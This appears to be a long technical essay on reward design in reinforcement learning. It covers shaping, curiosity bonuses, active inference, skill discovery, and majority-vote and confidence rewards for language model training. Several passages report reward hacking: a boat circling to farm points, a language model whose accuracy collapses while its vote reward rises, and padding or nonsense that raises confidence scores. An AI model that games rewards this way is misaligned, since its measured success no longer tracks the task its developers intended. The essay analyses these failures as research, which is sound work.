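With the potential-based bonus, walking to the goal scores higher than the other two by exactly the 0.9 it earns for arriving. If the designer removed the reward for arriving, all three would score the same, and the agent would have no task to learn.

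Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other kind of added bonus may make a worse policy look best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later identified every change to a reward function that preserves the best policies.

A bonus that doesn't change the ranking of policies can still help by giving the learner guidance earlier. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials built into its value estimates. The ideal potential, as Klassen points out, is the value function of the best policy. In the corridor, that function is 0.9 at the start and 1 next to the goal. Each correct step then earns a total of 0, while a step back from the square next to the goal earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, so the agent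 can recognise a mistake immediately. However, a designer who already had this value function would have little need to train the agent.

### What the theorem leaves alone

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original reward function, even if that function was badly chosen. If OpenAI had added a potential for progress round the course, circling in the lagoon would still have earned more reward than racing, because it already earned a higher score.

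The way a run ends also matters. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. The first earns 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. With γ at 0.9, an agent choosing between them gets 100 + 9 = 109 for the first ending and 900 for the second, before subtracting the same starting potential from both. The leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ has changed the best policy. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including when the programmer cuts it off after a fixed number of steps.

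Finally, the theorem concerns the best policy, which a real learner may never find. A misleading potential amounts to misleading initial estimates, which the learner takes time to correct. Knox adds that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions, including that the learner stores a separate value for each situation, which large neural networks don't do.

Designers often add hints to a reward without using a recognised method of keeping them harmless. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found that 13 added rewards for particular behaviour, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Of the eight they examined in detail, none used such a method or separated the hints from the reward for the actual task. They advise writing a reward for outcomes first and keeping any hints separate, so that the designer can see when the total reward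 rises while the reward for the task falls.

### One scale for everything

Even without bonuses, a reward function has to put everything the designer cares about on one scale. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, implies that this is always possible.

The relative sizes of rewards and penalties determine how an agent trades one outcome against another, and designers easily get them wrong. Suppose a car earns 1 for each stretch of road and loses 1 for crashing. A car that crashes after four stretches earns 3, and a car that stays parked earns 0. Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine published reward functions, and seven gave a higher total reward to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to staying parked.

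A reward function can also fail when it ranks the outcomes correctly. In another of Knox's examples, arriving earns 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A policy that arrives 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. The same is true of any policy that crashes less than one time in six and otherwise arrives. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, the designer would have to raise the penalty for a crash to almost 100,000. If the training code then clips every reward to between −1 and 1, as some code does, the penalty for crashing is no larger than the reward for arriving.

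Better weights would fix the car's reward function, but *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, proves that for some tasks no weights will work. The paper considers reward functions that may depend on the current situation, the action and the next situation, but not on anything earlier. For example, no such function can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

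A smaller example, close to another of theirs, shows why. A robot goes back and forth between rooms A and B and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants it to stick to one colour in A and the other in B, and doesn't mind which way round. Let $a_r$ and $a_b$ be what the robot earns over time from pressing red or blue in A, and $b_r$ and $b_b$ the same for B. The two acceptable policies earn $a_r + b_b$ and $a_b + b_r$. The two unacceptable ones earn $a_r + b_r$ and $a_b + b_b$. But

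$$(a_r + b_b) + (a_b + b_r) = (a_r + b_r) + (a_b + b_b)$$

so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. If the designer pays 1 for red in A and 1 for blue in B, the policy of red in A and blue in B earns most. The other acceptable policy earns nothing and comes last, behind pressing red everywhere.

How much this matters depends on what counts as expressing a task. A designer who only wants the robot to do the job in some acceptable way can use that reward and get red in A and blue in B every time. Abel and colleagues set a higher standard, which requires every acceptable policy to earn more reward than every unacceptable one. That standard is right if the designer wants to let the robot choose, or to use the reward to compare robots that have chosen differently.

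The designer can give the robot a memory. If the situation includes the colour of the last button, the designer can give a reward of 1 for pressing the other colour, and both acceptable policies earn 1 on every press after the first. An agent on a 10 × 10 grid that must keep moving in one direction needs to remember its first move, which increases the number of situations from 100 to about 400. Klassen describes a task from the work of Ng and colleagues in which an agent must collect numbered flags in order. Ng and colleagues likewise included the flags collected so far in the situation.

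This works, but someone has to know which part of the past matters. Keeping all of it soon becomes impractical, since 20 presses of two buttons already have more than a million possible histories. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function in a reasonable time if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. The second result can be a sign that the description of the situation leaves something out. They also drew tasks at random in small environments, mostly with four situations and three actions, and nearly every setting they tried included tasks that no reward function could express.

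Some objections to the reward hypothesis remain even with a longer memory. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues draw on a proof by Bowling and colleagues that a reward function can capture a set of preferences exactly when the preferences obey five axioms. One axiom requires any two outcomes to be either ranked or tied, so no reward function can represent the preferences of someone who thinks that happiness and justice can't be compared. Another rules out some common attitudes to risk, such as giving special weight to certainty. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that such preferences are confused and that a designer ought to fix them first. That may be right, but it turns the hypothesis into a claim about what goals should be like.

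### The written reward as evidence

Most designers arrive at a reward function by trial and error. They write one, train an agent, watch what it does and make changes. In Knox's survey, 92% of 24 expert practitioners had designed their latest reward function this way. The designer then knows only that the reward function works in the settings where they watched the agent. In experiments on Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid, Knox and colleagues found that the best reward function for one learning set-up could fall short with another.

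Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the agent itself should take this into account. Under their method, *inverse reward design*, the agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer intended. It assumes that the designer tended to choose a rule that produced good behaviour in the training environment:

$$P(\text{written} \mid \text{intended}) \propto e^{\beta V}$$

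Here $V$ is the intended return of the behaviour that the written rule produces in that environment, and β measures how reliably the designer chooses well. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention. In their main example, a designer writes rewards for crossing grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava, which the training maps didn't contain. A robot that takes the rule literally may walk across the lava, while theirs treats the rule as no evidence about lava and goes round it.

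The same reasoning applies to a boat race. Suppose a designer rewards a boat for hitting targets, having only watched boats on courses where the targets lead to the finish. A reward for finishing would have produced the same behaviour on those courses, so the agent can't tell from the choice of reward which the designer wanted. If it started out thinking the two equally likely, it still does. Now suppose the boat is on a course with a lagoon, where it can circle and keep hitting targets without finishing. A normal race is worth 1 under either intention. Circling is worth 1.2 if the designer wanted targets and 0 if the designer wanted a finish, which averages 0.6, so the boat should race. Circling is better only if the probability that the designer wanted targets is above 5/6.

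The result reverses if the designer's training course already had the lagoon. With β at 5, a designer who wanted the agent to hit targets would choose the target rule over the finishing rule with probability 0.73, and one who wanted it to finish would do so with probability 0.007. The agent then infers, with 99% confidence, that the designer wanted it to circle. OpenAI's agent trained on such a course, and OpenAI chose the score before anyone had seen what behavior it would produce there.

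## Rewards computed from the learner's own predictions

A designer can have the agent compute its reward from its own predictions, rather than write a reward rule for every task. In the most common version, the agent predicts what it will observe next, and the size of its error is its reward. Researchers call this a *curiosity reward*. An agent's predictions tend to be worst where it has the least experience, so the reward draws it towards places it hasn't explored.

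At each step the agent sees an observation $x_t$, takes an action $a_t$, and uses a prediction model $f$ to guess the next observation. Its reward is the squared distance between the guess and what it then sees:

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - x_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

The agent then trains $f$ on the new observation. If it repeats the same step, its prediction error and reward will both be smaller, so it gets more reward by going somewhere new.

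A reward computed from the learner's own predictions isn't circular, because the environment determines whether those predictions are correct. An agent that predicts an open door and finds a closed one is wrong, whatever its policy. But the policy affects how often the agent is wrong, because it determines which predictions the agent has to make.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari video games, and used the game scores only for evaluation. Predicting every pixel worked badly, so most of their agents predicted *features*, compressed descriptions of the image. One version learned its features by guessing which action the agent had just taken, and it scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. Another agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario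 Bros.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity raised the scores because game designers often place new things along the way to winning. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, a long run of hits leaves an unfamiliar pattern of bricks, while losing resets the wall to one the agent has seen many times. Curiosity may not help in games that lack this design, and in a few games the curious agents did worse than random play.

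Curiosity can also supplement a reward for the task. In a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the goal, an agent trained on that reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. An agent that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach the goal every time.

### Noise that stays surprising

An agent rewarded for its prediction error can get stuck watching a television that shows random static. It can't learn to predict the next frame, so its error stays high and it can collect reward for as long as it watches. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*.

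In one experiment, Burda and colleagues put a television in the nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents did eventually reach the goal consistently in longer runs. Like the boat circling in the lagoon, the agent can earn reward indefinitely by changing channels, without tampering with anything.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error. The agent may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack the information or capacity to predict it, or training may have failed to find a good model. Only the first cause, too few similar examples, is a good reason to explore.

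"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" uses a neural network with fixed random weights to turn each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers, and its error is the agent's reward. The same observation always gives the same list, so the correct answer is never random. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, the paper's best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. But the error can stay high when the agent watches television static, because each frame is an image the second network has never seen.

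### Rewarding improvement

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction error, and the same year he proposed rewarding the *decrease* in that error instead. With the second reward, an agent that learns nothing from watching static gets no reward for it, however surprising the static is.

Suppose an agent can look at one of two lamps. The left lamp is always on, and the right lamp is on or off at random with equal probability. The agent keeps a guess for each lamp between 0 (off) and 1 (on), starting at 0.5. Its error is the distance between its guess and the lamp's actual state, and after each look it moves its guess halfway to that state. The table shows the average reward under each rule, with improvement measured on a fresh look at the lamp.

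| Look | Error, left lamp | Error, right lamp | Improvement, left lamp | Improvement, right lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Total after 100 looks | 1.0 | 50 | 0.5 | 0 |

The random lamp gives an average error of 0.5 whatever the agent guesses, so an agent rewarded for error should watch it forever. An agent rewarded for improvement should watch the left lamp until it has learned the pattern. The total reward for improvement can't exceed the agent's initial error, because the successive differences telescope, as they did for the potential-based bonuses. This limit holds only if the agent also loses reward when its predictions get worse. If the designer rounds these losses to zero, an agent could gain extra reward by forgetting the pattern and relearning it.

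*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) extends the idea to everything the agent has ever observed. The agent stores its whole history, keeps looking for a shorter description of it, and earns a reward for each bit it saves. Discovering Newton's law of gravity would earn it a large reward, since a short formula replaces many separate records of falling objects. The agent earns nothing from white noise, which is incompressible, and soon stops earning rewards in a dark room because there is nothing left to compress.

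In practice, the result depends on how the agent measures its improvement. The method that needs the least computation compares the agent's error before and after training on the same observation. This fails in the lamp example because moving the guess halfway to what the random lamp on the right just did always halves the error on that observation. The agent therefore seems to improve by 0.25 on average at every look, forever. By the second look, the random lamp already gives more reward than the other lamp.

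Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compared these rewards on a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In half the grid, each cell's pattern was fixed. In the other half, the patterns changed at random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well each agent predicted the fixed patterns:

| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
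| Random network, predicting from the pixels | 6.84 |
| Improvement on the same observation | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |

A model that guesses 0.5 for every pixel has an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error had learned almost nothing about the fixed patterns. Rewarding improvement on the same observation worked much better, but still worse than moving at random, which is a strong strategy on an open grid. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to a single sample being unreliable.

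Their own method, in the last row, trains a second model to estimate the error that will remain once the agent has learned all it can. The reward is the current error minus that estimate. For the lamps, the estimate would approach 0.5 on the right and 0 on the left, so the agent would be rewarded only for what it can still learn.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, also use a second model, which estimates the error the agent would have made before its latest round of training. They tested their method on a task in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, and added an action that replaced the true observation with random numbers. Their agent covered 77% of the possible positions and speeds without the noise and 67% with it. An agent with the learned-feature curiosity that Burda and colleagues used covered more without the noise, at 91%, but only 13% with it.

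Hou and colleagues still describe robustness to noisy televisions as an open problem, and Bhaskara and Wang tested their method only on the grid. Learning progress has no agreed measure. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) treats it as an abstract target, with prediction error and the rate of change of that error both as proxies.

### Curiosity in language models

Researchers now train language models with curiosity bonuses, usually added to a task reward. *CDE* (2025) rewards a model for answers to which it assigns low probability, but caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward, because otherwise the model could get more reward by writing improbable nonsense.

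*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict how a language model's internal state will change with each piece of text it writes. The language model receives a bonus based on the prediction error, but only where it departs from its most likely choices. On five of six mathematical problems, such as finding better constants for inequalities, training with the bonus gave better average results than the same training without it. But the small network also learns how to describe the states it predicts, and if it gave every state the same description, its prediction error would be zero. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their method rules this out.

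Even a perfect measure of learning progress would not determine what the agent should learn. An agent could earn a steady reward by memorising telephone directories. Schmidhuber assumes that explaining the past better can only help with future tasks, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. The assumption is doubtful for an agent with limited time, because memorising directories takes time away from the task.

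### A reward for being right

A designer could also reverse the sign and reward the agent for accurate predictions. The agent then loses 0.5 reward each time it looks at the random lamp, but soon loses nothing when it looks at the lamp that is always on. It also loses nothing in a room with no light. If nothing else affects its reward, the agent should find a dark, silent room and stay there.

Critics raise this *dark-room problem* against a theory of the brain, associated with Karl Friston, that living things act to minimise surprise. *What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) offers the theory as a replacement for reward. It argues that reinforcement learning explains good behaviour as behaviour that maximises value, but defines value as whatever good behaviour maximises. According to the paper, this circularity explains nothing and discourages people from asking where the value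 function came from.

This is a fair criticism of a reward function inferred from behaviour, but not of one that an engineer writes before training starts. The question about origins is still a good one.

Friston and colleagues replace the reward function with *prior beliefs* about which states the agent will occupy. The surprise of an observation $s$ is

$$-\ln P(s \mid m)$$

where $m$ is the agent's model of the world, including those beliefs. The agent can reduce its surprise by changing its mind about what is happening or by acting so that its observations match its expectations. They call this *active inference*. On this account, an animal that firmly expects to be well fed eats because hunger would surprise it.

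Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, turn this into a way of ranking policies. The value of a policy π is higher the more closely its likely outcomes match the ones the agent expects:

$$Q(\pi) = -\sum_s P(s \mid \pi)\,\ln\frac{P(s \mid \pi)}{P(s \mid m)}$$

Suppose an animal expects to be fed with probability 0.9 and hungry with probability 0.1. It can stay in a dark room and certainly go hungry, hunt and be fed 80% of the time, or sit by a full larder.

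| Policy | Chance of being fed | Value under active inference | Expected reward, if reward is $\ln P(s \mid m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| Hunting | 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.54 |
| Larder | 1 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

The dark room comes last under both measures, and this is the standard reply to the objection. The relevant surprise is relative to the agent's beliefs, and a hungry animal in a dark room is in a state it did not expect, even though it can predict everything it will see. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might well expect a dark room.

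An ordinary reward maximiser prefers the larder, but the active-inference agent prefers hunting, because it expects to be hungry one time in ten and with the larder it never would be. Schwartenbeck and colleagues regard this preference for variety as an advantage, because it explains exploration without a separate bonus. For example, people vary their chocolate bars more than their cars because they care less which chocolate bar they get. But it is odd for an agent to prefer being hungry sometimes. The agent chooses the larder if its expectation of being fed is raised to 0.999, so the modeller has to set the strength of that belief as carefully as an engineer sets the size of a penalty.

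Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the objection by pointing to behaviour that is harder to explain as reducing surprise. People ride rollercoasters, read poetry and give to charity, and not all of this looks like useful exploration. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) reply that an agent that minimises its errors over the long term will seek out information and so leave the dark room. That may explain why people read maps, but it seems a less natural explanation of charitable giving. A defender can always add that donors believe they are generous, but then needs separate evidence that they hold this belief.

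### What fixes the beliefs

Schwartenbeck and colleagues treat an agent's goals as beliefs about what will happen to it, such as an animal's expectation of being fed. They hold these beliefs fixed, whatever the agent observes. Someone who expects sunshine and sees rain should change their mind, but a hungry animal must not conclude that it is the sort of animal that goes hungry. They also define the utility of an outcome as the logarithm of its prior probability. Because these goal beliefs don't change with evidence and rank outcomes by how much the agent should pursue them, they function much like a reward function.

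Replacing rewards with prior beliefs also leaves the problem it was meant to solve. Friston and colleagues show that prior beliefs can reproduce any optimal policy if the agent expects the transitions that the policy would produce. Similarly, the reward function $r_\pi$ made any policy optimal by rewarding the agent for following it. With prior beliefs, if an animal starves in a dark room, we can say that it expected to starve there. Such beliefs explain behaviour only if something other than that behaviour determines them.

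Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark write in *Controlled Optimism* that some bodily expectations are innate, some come from parents or peers, and others strengthen through habit as an agent repeats an action. An innate expectation or a parent's example can conflict with what the agent does. Habit is more troublesome, because if repeating an action strengthens the expectation of repeating it, and that expectation serves as the goal, then the agent's own choices determine what it should choose.

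Friston and colleagues explain the innate beliefs by natural selection, which they suggest may work like a statistician's choice between models. This ends the regress for an individual animal, because its need for water depends on which of its ancestors survived, and it cannot change that.

But evolution supplies only what worked for those ancestors. A strong liking for sugar was useful when sugar was scarce but is a poor guide in a supermarket. Prediction alone also cannot explain why selection favours some expectations over others, because selection depends on reproduction. An animal content to starve in the dark might predict very accurately, but it would leave no descendants.

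Engineers can copy this arrangement with two nested learning processes, a form of *meta-learning*. The inner process trains an agent on an intrinsic reward, and the outer one adjusts that reward so that the resulting agents score better on a separate measure. The searches by Singh and colleagues worked this way, using the number of meals an agent ate as the outer measure. If the researchers had instead scored each lifetime by how accurately the agent predicted its observations, the search might have produced agents that sat in a corner. For a machine, the regress ends when a person chooses the outer measure. The person can choose badly, but the learner's behavior has no effect on whether the measure is a good one.

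### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is all you need*, use a prediction about the agent itself. At the start of each run, the agent draws a number $z$ at random, which tells it which of its *skills* to perform. A classifier, which is a network that sorts inputs into categories, sees the resulting situation $s$ and tries to work out which number the agent drew. The agent's reward is

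$$r = \ln q(z \mid s) - \ln p(z)$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct number and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing it. With two equally likely skills, the agent earns ln 0.9 − ln 0.5 = 0.59 if the classifier is 90% sure of the right one, 0 if it can only guess, and at most 0.69. The agent and the classifier learn together, so the skills drift apart as the classifier gets better at recognising them. The simulated robots learned to walk and jump without any reward for doing so, and in several standard tasks one of the skills happened to solve the task.

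This reward doesn't encourage the agent to seek out a dark room or a screen of random noise. If both skills lead to the same room or screen, the classifier can't tell the skills apart and the agent earns nothing. A skill that ends up where the other usually goes earns a negative reward.

But the reward doesn't determine which skills the agent learns. Swapping the numbers of two skills makes no difference once the classifier has adjusted. The skills also don't have to be useful, as long as they are distinct. A robot could earn nearly the full 0.69 by raising its left hand for one skill and its right hand for the other, and a car could do so by crashing into the left wall or the right wall. An agent that can change the channel on a television could do so by leaving it on a different channel for each skill.

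A designer can exclude some of these cases by limiting the classifier's input. If the input is only the robot's position on the floor, the skills have to differ in where they move the robot, and raising a hand earns no reward. The same restriction also removes any reward for learning to jump on the spot.

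## Rewards taken from a model's agreement with itself

Developers can reward a language model for agreeing with itself, which lets them train it on questions that nobody has answered. The model answers each question several times, and the training program takes the most common answer as the label. Each reply that gives this answer earns 1, and the others earn 0. This is called *majority-vote reward*, although the winning answer only needs more votes than any other, not more than half. The method compares the model's answers only with one another, unlike a curiosity reward, which compares the agent's prediction with the next observation.

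Suppose the arithmetic program answers "What is 17 times 6?" eight times, giving 102 five times, 112 twice and 107 once. Because 102 is the most common answer, those five replies earn 1 and the other three earn 0, as they would with an answer key. With the average reward of 0.625 as the baseline, training makes 102 more likely and the other answers less likely. The program then answers again, and a new vote sets the next rewards.

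The method relies on wrong answers being more scattered than right ones. A multiplication problem has one correct product and many possible wrong ones, so the correct answer can win with well under half the votes. But if the program makes the same carrying error most of the time, the resulting wrong answer gets the most votes. On a single question, majority vote also fails the test for circularity, since the model's most common answer counts as right whatever it is.

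Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself is attractive because it needs no labels. Experts take a long time to write reference answers for difficult problems, and as models overtake experts, there may be nobody who can write them.

### Rewards for confidence

Other versions replace the vote with a reward for the model's confidence. A language model writes a reply as a series of short pieces of text called *tokens*, and at each step $t$ it gives every possible next token $v$ a probability $\pi_t(v)$. Let $y_t$ be the token it writes, $T$ the number of tokens in the reply and $V$ the number of tokens in its vocabulary. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards built from these probabilities.

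| Reward | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ | the model was likely to write exactly this reply |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ln \pi_t(y_t)$ | the typical token was likely |
| Negative entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_v \pi_t(v)\ln \pi_t(v)$ | only a few tokens were plausible at each step |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_v \frac{1}{V}\ln\frac{1/V}{\pi_t(v)}$ | the probabilities were far from equal |

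The vote also has softer forms. One gives each reply a reward equal to the share of sampled replies with the same answer, so if five of eight replies answer 102, each of those five earns 0.625. Another takes a second vote on a reworded version of the question and adds the two rewards.

A model can raise some of these scores without becoming more confident in its answer. Multiplying token probabilities penalises length. A reply of two tokens with probability 0.9 each scores 0.81, while a reply of 20 such tokens scores 0.12. Averaging the log-probabilities removes that penalty but rewards padding. Ten tokens with probability 0.5 each have an average log-probability of −0.69. If the model then repeats a phrase for another 90 tokens, each with probability 0.99, the average rises to −0.08.

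He et al. saw both failures when they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The probability reward produced answers that were too short, while average log-probability and negative entropy produced repetitive text. Majority vote and self-certainty lasted longer, without collapsing during the first pass through the problems. Majority vote has an advantage because it depends only on the final answer, so a reply's wording can't increase the reward.

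### How the majority grows

All these rewards tend to pay more for what the model already does. He and colleagues work out where this leads, and majority vote is the clearest case. Suppose that each round of training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)}\right]$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the current policy $\pi_k$, and β sets its strength. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total, so $r(y) - \beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_k(y))$ must be the same for every reply. Solving for π gives

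$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward is 1 for replies with the majority answer and 0 for the rest. Training therefore multiplies the probability of the first group by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the second group alone, and rescales everything. If the majority answer had a total probability $p$ before the round and $p'$ after it, then

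$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$ in each round. The growth is smaller in real training, which takes only a small step towards the maximum before drawing new samples and taking a new majority vote.

Suppose β is 1, we take the full step each time, and the arithmetic program's most common answer starts with a share of 0.4. That answer is 102 in one case and 112 in the other, where 102 comes second with a share of 0.35.

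| Round | Share of the majority answer | Accuracy if the majority is 102 | Accuracy if the majority is 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

After three rounds, a difference of five percentage points grows to 93% versus 4%. The average reward equals the share of the majority answer, so it is the same in both cases, and a developer could not use it to tell them apart.

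He et al. prove that the share of replies giving the majority answer converges to 1 if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every round of training makes real progress. In the limit, the model gives only replies with that answer, in the same relative proportions as before training. Researchers call this *sharpening*. On this account, training removes the minority answers and teaches the model no new way to solve the problem.

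To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained the model on four problems separately, drawing 1,024 samples at each step. The winning answer never changed, and on one problem its share rose from 13% to 99.8% in 50 steps. They only sketch a proof for the confidence rewards, and self-certainty doesn't fit the sketch because an unlikely reply can also have high self-certainty.

### The rise and the fall

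The same team compared majority vote with reference answers in longer runs. At first, the model trained on votes matched or outperformed the one trained on reference answers on three sets of competition problems. Then its accuracy fell while its majority-vote reward kept rising, which is a case of reward hacking.

Tuning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Taking more samples per question makes the vote more reliable, but it also made the model collapse sooner. With 32 samples the model collapsed within 180 steps and with 16 within 220, while with eight it stayed stable for a whole pass through the problems. In the view of He and colleagues, a clearer majority also pushes the model harder. A penalty for moving away from the original model, which their main runs left out, delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. When they combined everything that had made training more stable,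 the model still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

He and colleagues then trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using average log-probability as the reward instead of a vote. After 100 passes, the model's preferred answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training increased the model's confidence in its initial answer. The result seemed to depend on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct.

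Two further results don't fit the idea that training only sharpens each answer separately. He and colleagues picked six problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong and trained the model on each one separately. In every case, the model then solved two other problems that it had previously got wrong. They also trained it by majority vote on 32 problems they selected because the majority was wrong on almost all of them, and its accuracy on separate competition problems still improved. The formula for the odds can't produce such gains, because it treats each question as if the model had separate parameters for it.

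### Errors that cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) start from a similar puzzle in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. When Zuo and colleagues introduced majority-vote training as *test-time reinforcement learning*, they reported that a model's majority answer was correct on 66.4% of 500 mathematics problems before training and 85.2% afterwards. If training only made each question's most common answer more common, that percentage would not have changed.

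Their explanation is that a training step adds up the updates from a batch of questions and applies the sum to parameters that all the questions share. They found that in batches of at least 64 questions, a question's own update caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 questions, and they estimate that the combined update still raised the model's chance of answering correctly on 82% of them. A wrong label hardly affects its own question, so the harm it does depends on how it combines with other wrong labels.

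Picture each question's update as an arrow, whose direction is the change it would make to the parameters. For $B$ arrows of length 1, the length of their sum is

$$\sqrt{B\,\bigl(1 + (B-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

where ρ is the average cosine between pairs of arrows: 1 if they all point the same way, 0 if their directions are unrelated. At the start of training, updates based on reference answers had an average cosine of about 0.022 on questions where the majority was right. The errors from wrong votes had one of at most 0.0004, about the same as for rewards drawn at random. The first number looks tiny, but with 256 questions it gives a sum of length 41, against 17 for the errors. Larger batches widen the gap, because the common part of the correct updates grows in proportion to $B$ and unrelated errors grow only with its square root.

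Wilson and colleagues split the update from majority vote into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{ref}} + E_\perp$$

Here $G_{\text{ref}}$ is the update that reference answers would have given on the same replies, and λ measures *shrinkage*, the fraction of that update lost when votes replace the reference answers. $E_\perp$ is the part of the vote-based update perpendicular to $G_{\text{ref}}$, and it represents *misdirection*. Shrinkage does little harm because it works like a smaller step size, but misdirection changes what the model learns. After 20 steps of training on votes, λ was 0.02 and the misdirection was 24% as long as the reference update, so the vote-based update pointed about 14 degrees away from the reference update.

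Some of that angle comes from the limited number of questions in a batch. Two updates that both used reference answers, but on different questions, had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84. Wilson and colleagues corrected for this noise to estimate the cosine in a very large batch. On five models from the Qwen and Llama families, the estimated cosine between the majority-vote and reference-answer updates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013, and none of the estimates differed from 1 by more than the margin of error.

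They also tested the explanation by spoiling labels on purpose. If each 0 or 1 reward $r$ flips with probability ε, its expected value becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon$$

Subtracting the baseline removes the constant ε and leaves the original reward multiplied by $1 - 2\varepsilon$. Flipping 30% of labels at random should therefore shrink the expected update to 40% of its length without changing its direction. For comparison, Wilson and colleagues flipped about the same share of labels by a rule, marking the longest correct replies as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table gives the corrected cosine with the reference update on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

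| Labels flipped (approx.) | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The length rule pushes the model towards shorter replies on every question, so the errors add up. At 30%, the update points slightly away from the one that reference answers would give. Confidence rewards have a milder version of the same fault, since they favour a certain kind of reply on every question. Self-certainty had a corrected cosine of 0.90 on this model. On two Llama models the cosine was only 0.76 to 0.79, even after Wilson and colleagues removed the effect of length.

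Votes that pushed the model in the right direction at each step still produced a weaker model than reference answers did. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with votes and once with reference answers. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single reply on the 500 problems had risen by 24 percentage points with votes and 26 with reference answers. But the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 replies had risen from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with reference answers. Votes mainly taught the model to give its most common answer more often, while reference answers also changed which answer was most common.

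Training on votes did correct some wrong majorities. Among 66 of the hardest problems where the original model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 training steps. Wilson and colleagues found that majorities changed from wrong to right about a third as often between two sets of samples from the same model.

### Short runs and long runs

The sharpening theorem describes a single question whose answers have time to converge, while the cosines measure the direction of one update over many questions. Both results can be right because good updates from other questions can correct a wrong answer early on, and errors too small to matter in any one update can build up over hundreds.

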